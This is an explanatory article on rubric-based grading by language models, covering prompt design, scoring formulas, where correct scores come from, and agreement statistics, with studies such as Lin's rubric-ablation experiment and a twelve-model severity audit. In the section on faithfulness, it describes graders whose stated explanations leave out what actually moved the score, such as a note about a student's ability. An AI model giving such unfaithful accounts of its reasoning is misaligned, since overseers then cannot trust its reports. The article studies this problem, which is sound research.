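# Rubric-based grading by language models: reliability, correct scores and tests of faithfulness

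## How a language model grades with a rubric

A rubric is a written scoring standard that lists criteria, attaches points or defined levels to each one, and usually includes a rule for combining them into a total. Teachers use rubrics so that two people marking the same exam look for the same things. In rubric-based grading, a large language model (LLM) reads a question, a rubric and an answer, and assigns a score. Many papers call such a model a "judge", but "LLM grader" is plainer. Education researchers try these graders on student work. AI developers use them to score the output of other models in benchmarks and during training, where the score serves as a reward.

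*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for LLMs, lists four properties that distinguish a rubric from a bare score or loose feedback. A rubric's criteria are written in natural language, are explicitly related to one another, divide into independent units, and allow someone else to repeat the check. The last two are probably better read as aims, since many working rubrics have criteria that overlap or that two careful readers would apply differently.

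Automated essay scoring dates from 1966, when Ellis Page's Project Essay Grade estimated quality from features a computer could count, and the testing organization ETS has run its e-rater system since 1999 (Tian, Liu and colleagues, *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering*, 2026). Those systems fitted a statistical model to essays that people had already scored. General-purpose LLMs can grade from written instructions alone, and research on them as graders picked up in 2023, the year *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* was published.

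### A worked example

For example, an exam might ask "Why does ice float on water?" for 4 points. The rubric gives 2 points for saying that ice is less dense than liquid water, 1 point for describing how hydrogen bonds hold the molecules of ice in an open lattice, and 1 point for saying that a less dense body floats. The grader also gets an answer key (an official or reference answer): "Hydrogen bonds hold the molecules of ice in an open lattice, which takes up more room than the liquid. Ice is therefore less dense than liquid water, and a body less dense than the liquid around it floats."

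A student writes: "Ice is less dense than liquid water, because water gets bigger when it freezes. Things that are less dense than a liquid float on it."

| Criterion | Points available | What the answer contains | Mark | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice is less dense than liquid water | 2 | States it outright | 1 | 2 |
| Open, hydrogen-bonded lattice | 1 | Only that water "gets bigger when it freezes" | 0 | 0 |
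| A less dense body floats | 1 | States it outright | 1 | 1 |

The answer earns 3 of 4 points. It loses the lattice point because the rubric requires the structure, which the student does not mention. A lenient marker might still give the point because the student correctly mentions expansion on freezing, which is a consequence of the lattice.

### What goes into the prompt and what comes out

Language models that grade real tests and coursework receive much the same material. Tian and colleagues, several of whom work for an education software company, built a grader for Massachusetts state tests. Its prompt holds the test item, the official rubric, sample student answers at different score points and the grading instructions. They change only the student's work, so that every student is graded to the same standard. In *When LLMs Help*, Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) graded work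 from a proof-based university course by giving OpenAI's o3-mini the problem, the rubrics, the instructor's solution and the student's answer.

The answer key matters most when the model might get the question wrong itself. In mathematics, Tian and colleagues point out, the key supplies a verified result that the model would otherwise have to compute. But a key can also mislead the model. Mahinpei and colleagues found that their grader sometimes compared a student's proof directly with the instructor's and gave it a lower mark when the approach differed a lot. The answer key shows one way to earn the points, while the rubric determines whether a different approach earns them too.

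The output normally has a mark for each criterion, some explanation and a total. The open-source grading framework *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) has the model return one of three verdicts on a yes/no criterion (met, unmet or cannot assess), with an explanation of one or two sentences that cites the answer's text. The stricter German prompt in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) requires a single machine-readable record with exactly one entry per criterion. It allows a quotation or paraphrase of up to about 200 characters as evidence and forbids any other explanation. Neither format requires the model to add up the marks. Ordinary software can compute the total, which removes one possible source of error.

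Some systems split the work further. In *AutoSCORE*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) use one model call to find the parts of the answer relevant to the rubric and a second to assign the score. They worry that a model given a single prompt may overlook some criteria and overweight others. In one of their examples, a science question scored from 0 to 3, full marks require a valid conclusion and two improvements to the experiment. The first call records whether there is a valid conclusion and what improvements the student proposes, and the second reads that record together with the answer and the rubric. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) mark each checklist item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present), and make the model cite passages that software can check against the answer.

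The order of score and explanation looks like a formatting detail, but it matters for interpreting the explanation. A prompt in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* has the model explain first and then rate the response from 1 to 10. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), the score comes first and a brief justification follows. A language model produces text in sequence, each piece depending on what precedes it, so a justification written after the score cannot have caused the score. One written before it could have, though nothing guarantees that it did. (Models that reason at length before answering complicate this, since they may settle on a score in the reasoning.)

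### From marks to a total

Write w_i for the points attached to criterion i, and x_i for the mark on it, from 0 for nothing to 1 for full credit. When all the points are positive, the score is the weighted average

S = sum(w_i x_i) / sum(w_i).

For the ice answer, S = (2×1 + 1×0 + 1×1) / (2 + 1 + 1) = 3/4, or 0.75. Multiplying by the 4 points available gives back the 3 points. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, uses this formula with pass/fail marks. It then averages the scores across tasks, giving each task equal weight regardless of how many criteria it has. The weights must have a positive sum, since otherwise the division has no meaning.

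When the grader marks a criterion as one it cannot assess, *Autorubric* by default excludes that criterion from both the points earned and the points possible. If the grader marked the lattice criterion this way, the ice answer's score would rise from 3/4 to 3/3. A user can instead count the criterion as a failure, which would leave the score at 3/4.

Suppose the ice rubric also has a 1-point penalty for claiming that trapped air makes ice float. For this item, a mark of 1 means that the error is present. A student who adds the air claim to the answer above earns 2 + 0 + 1 − 1 = 2 points. The denominator usually includes only the positive weights, so this student scores 2/4. If it also included the penalty, the weights would sum to 3 and a perfect answer would score 4/3. With a 4-point penalty, the denominator would be zero.

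An answer's penalties can still exceed its credits. A student who writes only the air claim, for example, gets −1/4. *Autorubric* raises such scores to 0, and when a rubric contains only penalties, it starts the score at 1 and subtracts them. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026), in which 415 of 3,934 criteria carry negative weights, allows totals below 0. Both rules are defensible, but the first gives a bad answer and a terrible one the same score, while the second lets one terrible answer pull down an average. A reader comparing published scores needs to know which rule produced them.

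### Other ways to set up the grading

A grader can also compare two answers and pick the better one. Researchers call this pairwise judgment, and they call scoring one answer at a time pointwise judgment. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) classes rubric-based grading and educational feedback as pointwise because they need an absolute score. Comparing the ice answer with a classmate's might show which is better, but not whether either deserves 3. Comparison also takes more work as the number of answers grows. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that k answers need k scores but up to k(k−1)/2 comparisons, so a class of 30 would need 30 scores or as many as 435 comparisons.

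For ranking, though, comparing answers in pairs may well work better than scoring them with a rubric. *SoK* (2026), a review of grading for legal answers, describes a study in which raters' pairwise judgments recovered the order of the quality levels almost perfectly, while their rubric scores barely recovered it. But the same review reports that on US exams, a pairwise judge given the rubric only matched ordinary rubric grading.

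A holistic rubric produces one overall mark, while an analytic rubric produces a mark for each criterion. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) describes holistic rubrics as faster to apply but less informative. In the ice example, a student given only "3 out of 4" would not learn that they should read about hydrogen bonds. A researcher would also have much less to check. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) found moderate to high agreement between strong open-weight models and human raters on overall essay marks, but this agreement did not hold uniformly for marks on separate traits.

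A grader can read the whole rubric in one model call and still return a separate verdict on each criterion. The argument for one call per criterion comes from the halo effect, a long-documented tendency of human raters to give higher marks on other qualities when one quality impresses them. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* puts all of a task's criteria, between 16 and 77, in one request. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran LLM graders both ways on samples from seven benchmarks and reached the same main conclusions about how the graders compare with cheaper classifiers. The study did not set out to measure halo effects, so this is only indirect evidence about them.

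A criterion can be yes/no or have graded levels. With a yes/no criterion the grader decides, in the words of Chen and colleagues, "whether" rather than "how much". Graded levels keep more information. A student who writes that ice is "lighter" than water partly understands density, but a yes/no criterion forces the grader to give full credit or none. With levels, however, models can bunch their scores on one level, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) also showed, in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, that a list of levels works like a multiple-choice question, in which models favor options at particular positions. *Autorubric* therefore shuffles the levels and ties the points to each level's label, not its position. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend yes/no criteria where there is a defensible threshold and levels where differences of degree are meaningful, as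 they seem to be in the ice example.

### Four questions about one score

Suppose a grader reads the ice answer and returns a score of 3 with the comment "Correct on density and floating; does not mention the lattice." Although nothing looks wrong, there are still four separate things to find out about the score, and evidence about one is often little help in judging the others.

Reliability is how consistent scores are across repeated runs, different graders and new versions of a model. Agreement statistics measure it.

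The correct score is 3 because the rubric assigns 3 to this answer whoever grades it, although not every rubric fixes a single score. A grader that treats any mention of expansion as a description of the lattice will return 4. It may return 4 a hundred times in a row, in which case its scores are perfectly reliable but incorrect.

A correct total does not show that the grader applied these criteria. A grader could award the lattice point for "gets bigger", miss the sentence about floating, and still reach the correct total, 2 + 1 + 0 = 3. Another might ignore the rubric and judge that the answer deserves about three-quarters of the points. Changing the rubric would expose both problems. If the density criterion were worth 1 point and the lattice criterion 2, the correct score would fall to 2, and a grader that still returned 3 would not be following the rubric. Hong and colleagues use the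 term "rubric execution drift" for a related failure, in which the grader's reading of the same criteria shifts with the wording of the prompt, the order of the criteria or the model. The term combines unreliability with failure to follow the rubric, which are worth separating because a grader that ignores the rubric completely can still score very consistently.

A grader's explanation can be true of the student's answer and still be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't report how the grader reached its score. For example, the prompt might also contain a note saying that the student is weak at science. With the note, the grader gives 3 and comments that the lattice is missing. Without it, the same grader gives 4, accepting "gets bigger" as close enough. The 3 and every mark behind it are correct, and the comment is true, but it is unfaithful because it leaves out the note that changed the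 score.

Reading the comment more carefully would not reveal this. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses a second model to check whether a grader's explanation logically supports its verdict. The comment on the ice answer would pass, since a missing lattice is a good reason to withhold the lattice point. Similarly, software can confirm that a cited sentence is in the answer, but not that the sentence decided the mark. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) cites a growing body of work suggesting that models' explanations may not reflect the computation behind their outputs. *Autorubric* requires an explanation with every verdict, but it includes a warning from Rao and Callison-Burch that such explanations are "post-hoc rationalizations" and no replacement for human review. In the ice example, finding out what had moved the score required a second run without the note.

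## When a score has a correct value

The ice answer has a correct score because its rubric leaves little to decide. Each criterion names a fact, the student either states it or doesn't, and the points add up to 3. A lot of real grading requires more judgment. According to Ofqual's *Opportunities for improving quality of marking*, a 2018 summary of research by England's exam regulator, some assessments have a single right mark for each answer, which examiners should always award, while in others expert examiners can legitimately give the same answer different marks.

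Ofqual also sorts disagreements between examiners by cause. Some are plain errors, where an examiner skips a step in the procedure or loses concentration. Others arise because an examiner is unsure what a student meant, which is more common in biology, or what the criterion covers, which is more likely in English language. When the examiner is unsure, more than one mark can be legitimate, so an LLM grader that gives a different mark has not necessarily made a mistake. To measure a grader's accuracy, an evaluator therefore has to establish that the answers have correct scores and where those scores come from.

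### Five sources, from strongest to weakest

The strongest source of a correct score is an answer that someone wrote to earn that score. The other sources, from strongest to weakest, are criteria that a program can check, an official answer key, agreement among experts and one person's mark. The ranking depends on how much judgment is needed to score a particular answer, from none for a blank page to complete reliance on judgment for one person's mark.

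Someone could build an answer with a known score by deleting the first sentence, about the lattice, from the answer key for the ice question. The remaining text earns 3 of 4 points, and nobody has to interpret a student's wording to know it. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) similarly made seven copies of a finished data science project, planted one error in each, and had seven models grade every copy three times. The grading rules give 0 to any project that uses generated data in its main paper. One copy's script generated random numbers and attributed them to the US Geological Survey, so its correct score is 0. Six of the models gave it 0, but Claude Haiku 4.5 gave it 100%.

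For the other six errors, the correct score is known less precisely. The rubric does not set an exact deduction for naming the wrong data source, for example, so we know only that the score should fall, or at least not rise. Averaged over the graders, the copies with these errors scored between 90% and 95%, against 95% for the clean copy. Claude Opus 5.5 gave 85% to a copy that claimed a causal effect but estimated an association, which should have scored no higher than the clean copy's 82%. However, Alexander also found that one grader's repeated scores for the same project differ by almost 4 points on average, so the 3-point gap may well be noise.

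Answers written to earn a particular score are weaker evidence when a model writes them. Šindelář, Prášil and colleagues (2026), in *Training data generation for context-dependent rubric-based short answer grading*, needed a public substitute for confidential answers from PISA, the international test of teenage students. They had gpt-oss-120b write answers meant to earn full, partial or no credit, then had it check the answers and discarded those it judged to have missed their target. A remaining answer has its intended score only if the model reads the rubric correctly, which is the ability that a test of graders is supposed to measure.

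For some criteria, it is also hard to write an example whose correct score is known in advance. Rao and Callison-Burch created CHARM-100, a set of 100 chatbot conversations, by having a language model write each conversation together with its reference labels. In a second annotation pass, 50 of the conversations were judged without access to those labels. Agreement averaged 0.687 on kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.870 for how natural a response sounds but only 0.506 for whether its length is right. A response written to be too brief may not seem too brief to another reader. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore treat their labels as working references and do not claim that each one has been established as correct.

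A program can decide whether code runs, whether an essay reaches 500 words or whether a number falls within a stated range. Its verdict doesn't vary, and anyone can read the rule behind it. But it can give wrong marks when the rule stands in for a question of meaning. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports on exact string matching, which accepts an answer only if its text is the same as the reference. On 141 answers, it accepted none of the 26 wrong ones but rejected 48 of the 115 correct ones. A looser rule, which looks for the reference inside a longer answer, rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted 2 wrong ones. Program-checked criteria therefore deserve to be rated highly only when the criterion itself is mechanical. If the criterion is "names the right city", a string match is fast and consistent, but some of its marks will be wrong.

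An official answer key has an exam board's authority and exists before the grader runs, but someone still has to decide whether a particular answer is equivalent to the one in the key. Without a key, several experts can mark the answer separately and compare their marks. If they all give the same mark, it is unlikely to be the result of one expert's slip, though experts who trained together may share a mistaken reading.

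*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that when researchers treat one person's label as the truth, the error rates they calculate for an LLM grader measure its agreement with that person, not its correctness. Human marks can also fail to show which criteria an answer met. Rao and Callison-Burch examined RiceChem, a collection of college chemistry answers in which teaching assistants had marked each criterion true or false. For one question, 13 students had full marks but every criterion marked false, because the assistants had graded those answers as a whole. A grader that marked each criterion correctly would disagree with the reference on all 13 answers. Another 51 of the 298 answers to that question had manual adjustments of 1 or 2 points that no criterion explained.

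### Hard cases for the ranking

Suppose a student writes that a kilogram of water takes up more space once it freezes, and that this is why ice stays on top. The answer earns the 2 points for the rubric's density criterion, because taking up more space for the same mass is what "less dense" means. The answer key does not mention kilograms, so a string match would reject the answer, but when the key omits a valid answer, the score depends on the criteria.

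That remedy fails if the key has already shaped the criteria. *Rubricon* (2026), which describes a system that generates rubrics automatically, reports an attempt to have a model compare responses with one expert's answer and turn every shortcoming it found into a new criterion. The new criteria tended to treat the expert's particular choices as requirements. A grader that deducts points from a valid alternative under such a rubric is scoring correctly, so the fault is in the rubric and following it more carefully does not help. Graders may also rely on a key when they should disregard it. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), models gave near-zero marks to some correct answers that differed from a deliberately wrong solution.

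Most of the higher-ranked sources of a correct score don't work for essays. Nobody can construct an essay so that its correct score is exactly 17 out of 25. A program can count the words but can't judge the argument, and there is usually no answer key. A blank page still gets the lowest score, but for anything else the best remaining source is agreement among experts.

How closely raters agree depends heavily on the task. In *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026), two trained raters scored nearly 15,000 pieces of narrative writing by American students in grades 6 to 8, on a scale from 0 to 4. They gave exactly the same score about 91.4% of the time, which is evidence that essay marks aren't arbitrary.

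In English national exams, senior examiners mark some answers in advance and slip them unannounced into other examiners' work. Exam boards call the senior mark "definitive". In *Marking consistency metrics*, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira used 16.4 million pairs of marks, nearly all from such checks, to estimate the chance that a candidate receives the definitive grade for a whole qualification. The estimates ranged from 0.96 for a qualification in mathematics to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. The figures come from 2017 exams, and Sherwood notes in the education magazine *SecEd* that Ofqual published them just once.

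These results can be reconciled, because a five-point scale leaves little room to disagree, while a grade depends on many marks and can change whenever the total crosses a boundary. The 0.52 chance of receiving the definitive grade does not mean that 48% of candidates got the wrong grade, because the exam boards' systems record one legitimate mark for each answer even when several exist. Rhead and colleagues expect that counting the others would raise the figure. They also concede that the definitive mark may be wrong where most examiners settle on a different one. In every qualification, the chance of receiving the definitive grade or one next to it was above 0.95. For essays, it seems more honest to give a range of correct scores and count a grader as wrong only when its score falls outside that range.

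A wrong answer key is the hardest case, and answer keys are wrong more often than their authority suggests. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. A month later, Epoch AI had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). *HLE-Verified* (2026), an audit of the 2,500 expert-level questions in Humanity's Last Exam, passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

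Researchers sometimes find wrong keys by looking for questions that all or nearly all models get "wrong". *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, flagged every multiple-choice question on which at most one model matched the key and then checked those questions by hand. In one high-school exam with 25 such questions, two keys were wrong. The method takes little work, but it can't catch a key that contains a mistake models also tend to make, because the models then match the key and the question isn't flagged.

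### Correct by the rubric and true in the world

The correct score is whatever the rubric assigns, even when its key is wrong. Answers that earn points are usually true, but a false answer can earn points if the key is wrong. If the ice rubric gave its 2 points for saying that trapped air makes ice float, a grader would be correct to award them to a student who wrote that, even though the claim is false. A grader that refused would be right about the physics but would give the wrong score.

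Exam authorities sometimes have to set a question's correct score themselves. Lalitha (2026), in *Re-NEET blunders*, reported that one question in India's medical entrance exam had no correct answer, so the testing agency would drop it and give all students four bonus marks. Four is then the correct score on that question for every candidate, including those who guessed, but it doesn't show what any of them knew.

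Official reference answers can also contradict the benchmark's own rules. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) audits benchmarks in which a model must apply written rules to a case. In a tax benchmark, the instructions set a floor of zero on one line of the calculation, but the program that produced the reference answers left the floor out. Restoring it changed 27 of the 300 answers. A model that followed the instructions exactly would have lost marks. A reader can find this kind of error without knowing tax law, by comparing the reference answers with the written rules.

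Such a conflict does not always show which side is wrong. In a second benchmark, on how much property a debtor can protect from creditors, the final reference answer of $8,200 exceeded the maximum reported elsewhere in the reference material. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* claims only that the two figures are inconsistent, not that either is legally correct. To settle that, someone would have to work out the law, and would then be judging what is true rather than what the rubric assigns.

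### What errors in the reference marks do

Suppose that 10% of the yes/no marks in a reference set are wrong, at random. A perfect grader then appears to be 90% accurate, because it disagrees with the reference wherever the reference is wrong. A grader that is really 90% accurate appears to be 82% accurate. Of its marks, 81% are correct where the reference is also correct (0.9 × 0.9), and another 1% match because both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1). If a is the grader's true accuracy and e is the share of reference marks that are wrong, then

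apparent accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

The second term is needed because a yes/no mark can be wrong in only one way, so two wrong marks always match. The formula also implies that reference errors shrink the measured gap between graders. If e is 0.1, a true gap of 10 points is measured as 8, and if e is 0.5, it disappears. The chance of at least one reference error also grows with the number of criteria. If an answer has four yes/no criteria and each reference mark has a 10% chance of being wrong, all four marks are right for only about 66% of answers.

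If e is known, subtracting e from the apparent accuracy and dividing by 1 − 2e recovers the true accuracy, so 82% becomes 90% again. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* gives a more general correction for a human marker who passes good work at one rate and bad work at another. It requires the two rates to differ, since a marker who passes both equally often provides no information. It also requires the grader's errors to be independent of the marker's, given the true quality of the work.

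Changing that condition can change the estimated accuracy substantially. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) scores graders against labels from another model and then estimates how they would have done against human labels. Its correction instead assumes that a grader's agreement with a label is independent of whether the label is right. If a grader matches 90% of a set of labels and 90% of those labels are right, the grader's true accuracy is 82% under this assumption. From the same observations, it is 100% if the grader's errors and the labels' errors are independent.

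Shared errors can even reverse a comparison. A grader that is wrong on exactly the 10% of answers that the reference gets wrong appears 100% accurate, while a perfect grader appears 90% accurate. Errors could easily be shared when the grader and the source of the labels are related models, or when the same misleading answers fool both. The only way to detect this is to mark a sample of answers again more carefully. *BERT-as-a-Judge* examined cases where the human and model labels disagreed and attributed 19% to a person's reading error and 17% to the model's, so neither set of labels could be assumed correct.

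Reference errors are also often skewed in one direction. All 48 of the string-matching errors described above marked correct answers wrong. Measured against those marks, a perfect grader would appear 66% accurate and too lenient, because it would disagree only by passing answers the reference had failed. In *HLE-Verified*, eight models gained 7 to 10 points on average after the team repaired the benchmark, and 30 to 40 points on the items whose question or answer had been faulty. Some of the benchmark's apparent difficulty may therefore have come from errors in its answer key.

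### An exam with two fixed points

The most direct evidence on how much the written standard contributes to grading comes from Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, published in August. Lin built a tool that turns exam papers into benchmarks. An expensive model reads each paper once and extracts the questions, the official answers and any scoring criteria, and cheaper models then do all the grading. The plan makes sense only if cheap models grade as well as expensive ones when they have the standard in front of them. (Lin counts the official answer as part of the rubric. Here "criteria" and "answer key" stay separate, because the experiment pulls them apart.)

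The test used 24 open-ended questions in subjects from physics to civics, each worth 1 to 25 points, from three Taiwanese national exams of 2024 to 2026. Lin chose six questions at each of four levels of published guidance, from no criteria to rubrics with several criteria. Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each ran at low, medium and high reasoning effort, giving six configurations. Each configuration answered every question and graded the answers from all six.

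Lin added two answer sheets whose correct scores were known in advance. One was empty and should earn nothing. The other contained the official answers and should earn full marks, except on eight questions for which the exam board publishes no answer. Six graders each marked eight sheets of 24 questions three times, producing 3,456 grades.

The graders got both ends of the scale right. They gave the empty sheet 0 in all 432 gradings and the reference sheet an average of 0.990 of full marks. Only three of the reference sheet's 288 gradings were below 0.9, and all three were zeros from graders that gave the same answer full marks on both other attempts. These results rule out the possibility that the graders agree perfectly on meaningless scores. But the checks are easy to pass, since a grader with the official answer in its prompt only has to notice that the reference sheet repeats it. There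 is no comparable way to establish the correct score of a half-right answer.

Lin measures agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than between the graders. The ICC for the six graders was 0.922 (95% confidence interval 0.815 to 0.966). Differences between the answers accounted for 95.6% of the variance in scores, and differences between the grading models accounted for 0.2%. The calculation pools answers to different questions, so some of that 95.6% reflects the difficulty of the questions as well as the skill of the writers.

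Raising reasoning effort from low to high lifted GPT-5.6 Luna's score as a writer from 0.790 to 0.934 of full marks, but did not improve Claude Sonnet 5's. When the same models graded, changing the effort moved neither one's average score by more than 0.006. Lin also tested the more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 as graders, again at three levels of effort. Their scores were as close to the cheap panel's consensus as the cheap graders' own. The most expensive pair of graders agreed with each other slightly less than the cheapest pair, with an ICC of 0.813 against 0.913. Stronger graders brought no measurable benefit on these questions, but the cheap models are cheap only compared with others in their families, and Lin does not claim that much weaker models would be good enough.

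### Removing the criteria, then the key

To find out what the graders were relying on, Lin had all six mark the eight sheets again on the twelve questions with the fullest rubrics, under two conditions. In one, they saw the official answer but no criteria or levels. In the other, they saw only the question and the answer being marked.

| What the grader had besides the question and answer | ICC | Median spread between writers, against the full rubric | Change in mean score (share of full marks) |
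|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria, levels and answer key | 0.880 | 100% | – |
| Answer key only | 0.888 | 114% | +0.016 |
| Neither | 0.628 | 68% | +0.074 |

Removing the criteria and levels did not change reliability. Removing the key as well reduced the ICC to 0.628 and inflated scores by 0.074 of full marks. The reference sheet's score fell to 0.957, so the graders still recognized most official answers as good without the key. Effort also began to matter once the key was removed, with GPT-5.6 Luna's scores differing from the full-rubric consensus by 0.143 at low effort and 0.114 at high effort.

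Removing the guidance harmed grading on some questions more than others. The spread column covers the five questions on which the writers' original scores differed appreciably. With no guidance, the writers kept 108% of their original spread on a mathematics question and 102% on one civics question. A grader can solve these questions itself and mark against its own solution. On questions where the grader needs the key to check an answer, the spread fell to between 30% and 36%. Without the key, a plausible wrong answer looks much like a right one, so weak answers gain marks and score closer to strong ones, which fits the rise in average scores. Lin writes that "grading turns back into answering", so scores again depend on the grader's own ability.

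The experiment doesn't show that criteria are unnecessary, because it measured whether the graders agreed, not whether they were correct. A grader given only the key to the ice question would see three ideas but not that density is worth 2 points and the others 1 each. Six graders could all assume equal weights, agree closely and return the wrong total. The headline numbers also don't show that three of the twelve questions are writing tasks with no official answer. For those, removing the criteria left the grader with only the question, so the evidence that a key alone is enough comes from the other nine.

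On those writing tasks, unlike the others, the graders scored the six writers' essays within 0.04 of one another whatever guidance they had, even a 26-level rubric. In the main experiment, answers to the six questions without published criteria, mostly writing tasks, also received nearly identical scores. Because the scores varied so little between answers, the ICC was only 0.466. The graders disagreed about any given answer by 0.080 of full marks on average, no more than the 0.085 to 0.092 on questions with detailed rubrics.

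Lin leaves two explanations open. Six configurations of two capable models may write essays of about the same quality, or the graders may be unable to tell better prose from worse. If the graders can't tell, the missing key is probably part of the reason. A grader using a 26-level scale knows that 19 is better than 18 but has no example of either, and a grader that gives every competent essay about 0.85 will look very stable. Essays by people of known and varied ability would help distinguish between the explanations, as would scores from human markers.

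No human marker scored any of the study's answers, so apart from the two fixed points there is no correct score to compare the graders with. Models wrote all the answers, which may make them easier or harder to grade than students' work. The best writer averaged 0.934, so close to the top that the experiment barely tests whether the graders can tell good answers from very good ones. The ablations used twelve questions, all in Traditional Chinese and from one country's exams, and each was graded once per condition. Within those limits, the drop from 0.888 to 0.628 is strong evidence that these graders depended on the key for their agreement, but it cannot show how often the scores they agreed on were correct.

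## Whether graders repeat themselves and agree

Lin's figure of 0.922 is an ICC, one of several statistics that measure agreement. Whether two graders look interchangeable or far apart can depend on the statistic. Researchers use these statistics to compare a grader with itself on a second run, another model, its next version or a person.

### What the agreement statistics measure

Exact agreement is the share of answers to which two graders give the same mark. It can be high by chance when one mark is very common. If two graders each pass 95 of the same 100 answers and have no failures in common, they still agree on 90 answers, all of them passes.

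Cohen's kappa corrects for chance. Write p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement to expect if each grader gave out the same mix of marks at random. Then

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_e is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so kappa is −0.05, slightly worse than chance. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that real graders also show high raw agreement but chance-corrected coefficients near or below zero.

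However, kappa is unstable when one mark dominates. If the two graders had agreed on just two of the failures, kappa would have been 0.37. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) describes similar swings in ratings of text extracted from court judgments. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, therefore recommend publishing the confusion matrix, a table of how often each pair of marks occurred, alongside any single coefficient. In this example, the matrix would show that the graders agreed on none of the failures.

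Plain kappa also treats a disagreement between 3 and 4 the same as one between 0 and 4. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a 4-point gap counts 16 times as much as a 1-point gap. Correlation instead measures whether two graders' scores rise and fall together along a straight line.

Five invented essays show how far these statistics can diverge:

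| | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Essay 3 | Essay 4 | Essay 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 500 | 600 | 700 | 800 | 900 |
| Grader B | 400 | 500 | 600 | 700 | 800 |

Grader B scores every essay 100 points lower than grader A. The correlation is still a perfect 1, because subtracting a constant doesn't change how scores vary together. Exact agreement is 0 and kappa is −0.19. QWK is 0.80, because the average squared gap is 10,000, a fifth of the 50,000 expected if the scores were paired at random. The ICC is 0.83 in the form for absolute agreement, which counts the gap, and 1 in the form for consistency, which ignores constant differences. *CoEval* (2026) uses the consistency form for its panels of graders. If the pass mark is 600, essay 2 passes with grader A and fails with grader B.

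A reader can't tell from these numbers that the gap is 100 points or that it always runs in the same direction. A QWK of 0.80 could also come from scattered disagreements between equally severe graders. Detecting a difference in severity requires comparing the average scores.

Comparing a statistic for absolute scores with one for rankings can show how graders disagree. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had three models grade 200 samples on each of its metrics. It reports both Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among any number of graders, and the correlation between the graders' rankings. The two were nearly identical, even on metrics where agreement was poor. On those metrics, the graders were therefore ordering the answers differently, which a difference in severity alone would not cause.

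Reliability coefficients also depend on how much the answers vary. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-item checklists, using answers written so that every correct mark was known. A standard coefficient of internal consistency was 0.5223 on the model's marks and 0.5231 on the error-free marks, so its modest value was not evidence of poor grading. In simulations with the error rate held at 4.72%, making the answers more varied raised the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. A reported reliability of 0.5 or 0.7 therefore means little unless readers also know how much the answers varied.

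### Twelve graders on the same essays

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured severity directly by having many models mark the same essays. The August preprint covers 2,377 essays. Of these, 977 are Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which has five criteria worth up to 200 points each. The other 1,400 are English essays from a public collection called ASAP, each marked by two trained raters. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen each scored the Portuguese essays at least three times, and eleven of them also scored the English ones. The audit, including follow-up tests, took 110,571 calls and cost about $460. Sunkavalli pre-registered it, fixing the hypotheses and tests before collecting data, although no outside party can confirm the date.

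On the Portuguese essays, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human marks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below them, a difference of 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Eleven of the twelve models were stricter than the human graders, but every model's correlation with the human marks was between 0.47 and 0.56. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest correlation, although its scores averaged 147 points below the human marks.

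The human marks are a weak reference because they come from online correction platforms that don't identify the markers. It is therefore unclear how far the models are too strict and how far the human markers are too generous. The gap between models doesn't depend on the human marks.

The English essays provide a better comparison with people. The two trained raters differed in average severity by at most 1% of the score range, while the strictest and most lenient models differed by 15% to 33%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because eleven graders will usually span a wider range than two. Using standard deviations instead, Sunkavalli found that severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much among the models as between the raters.

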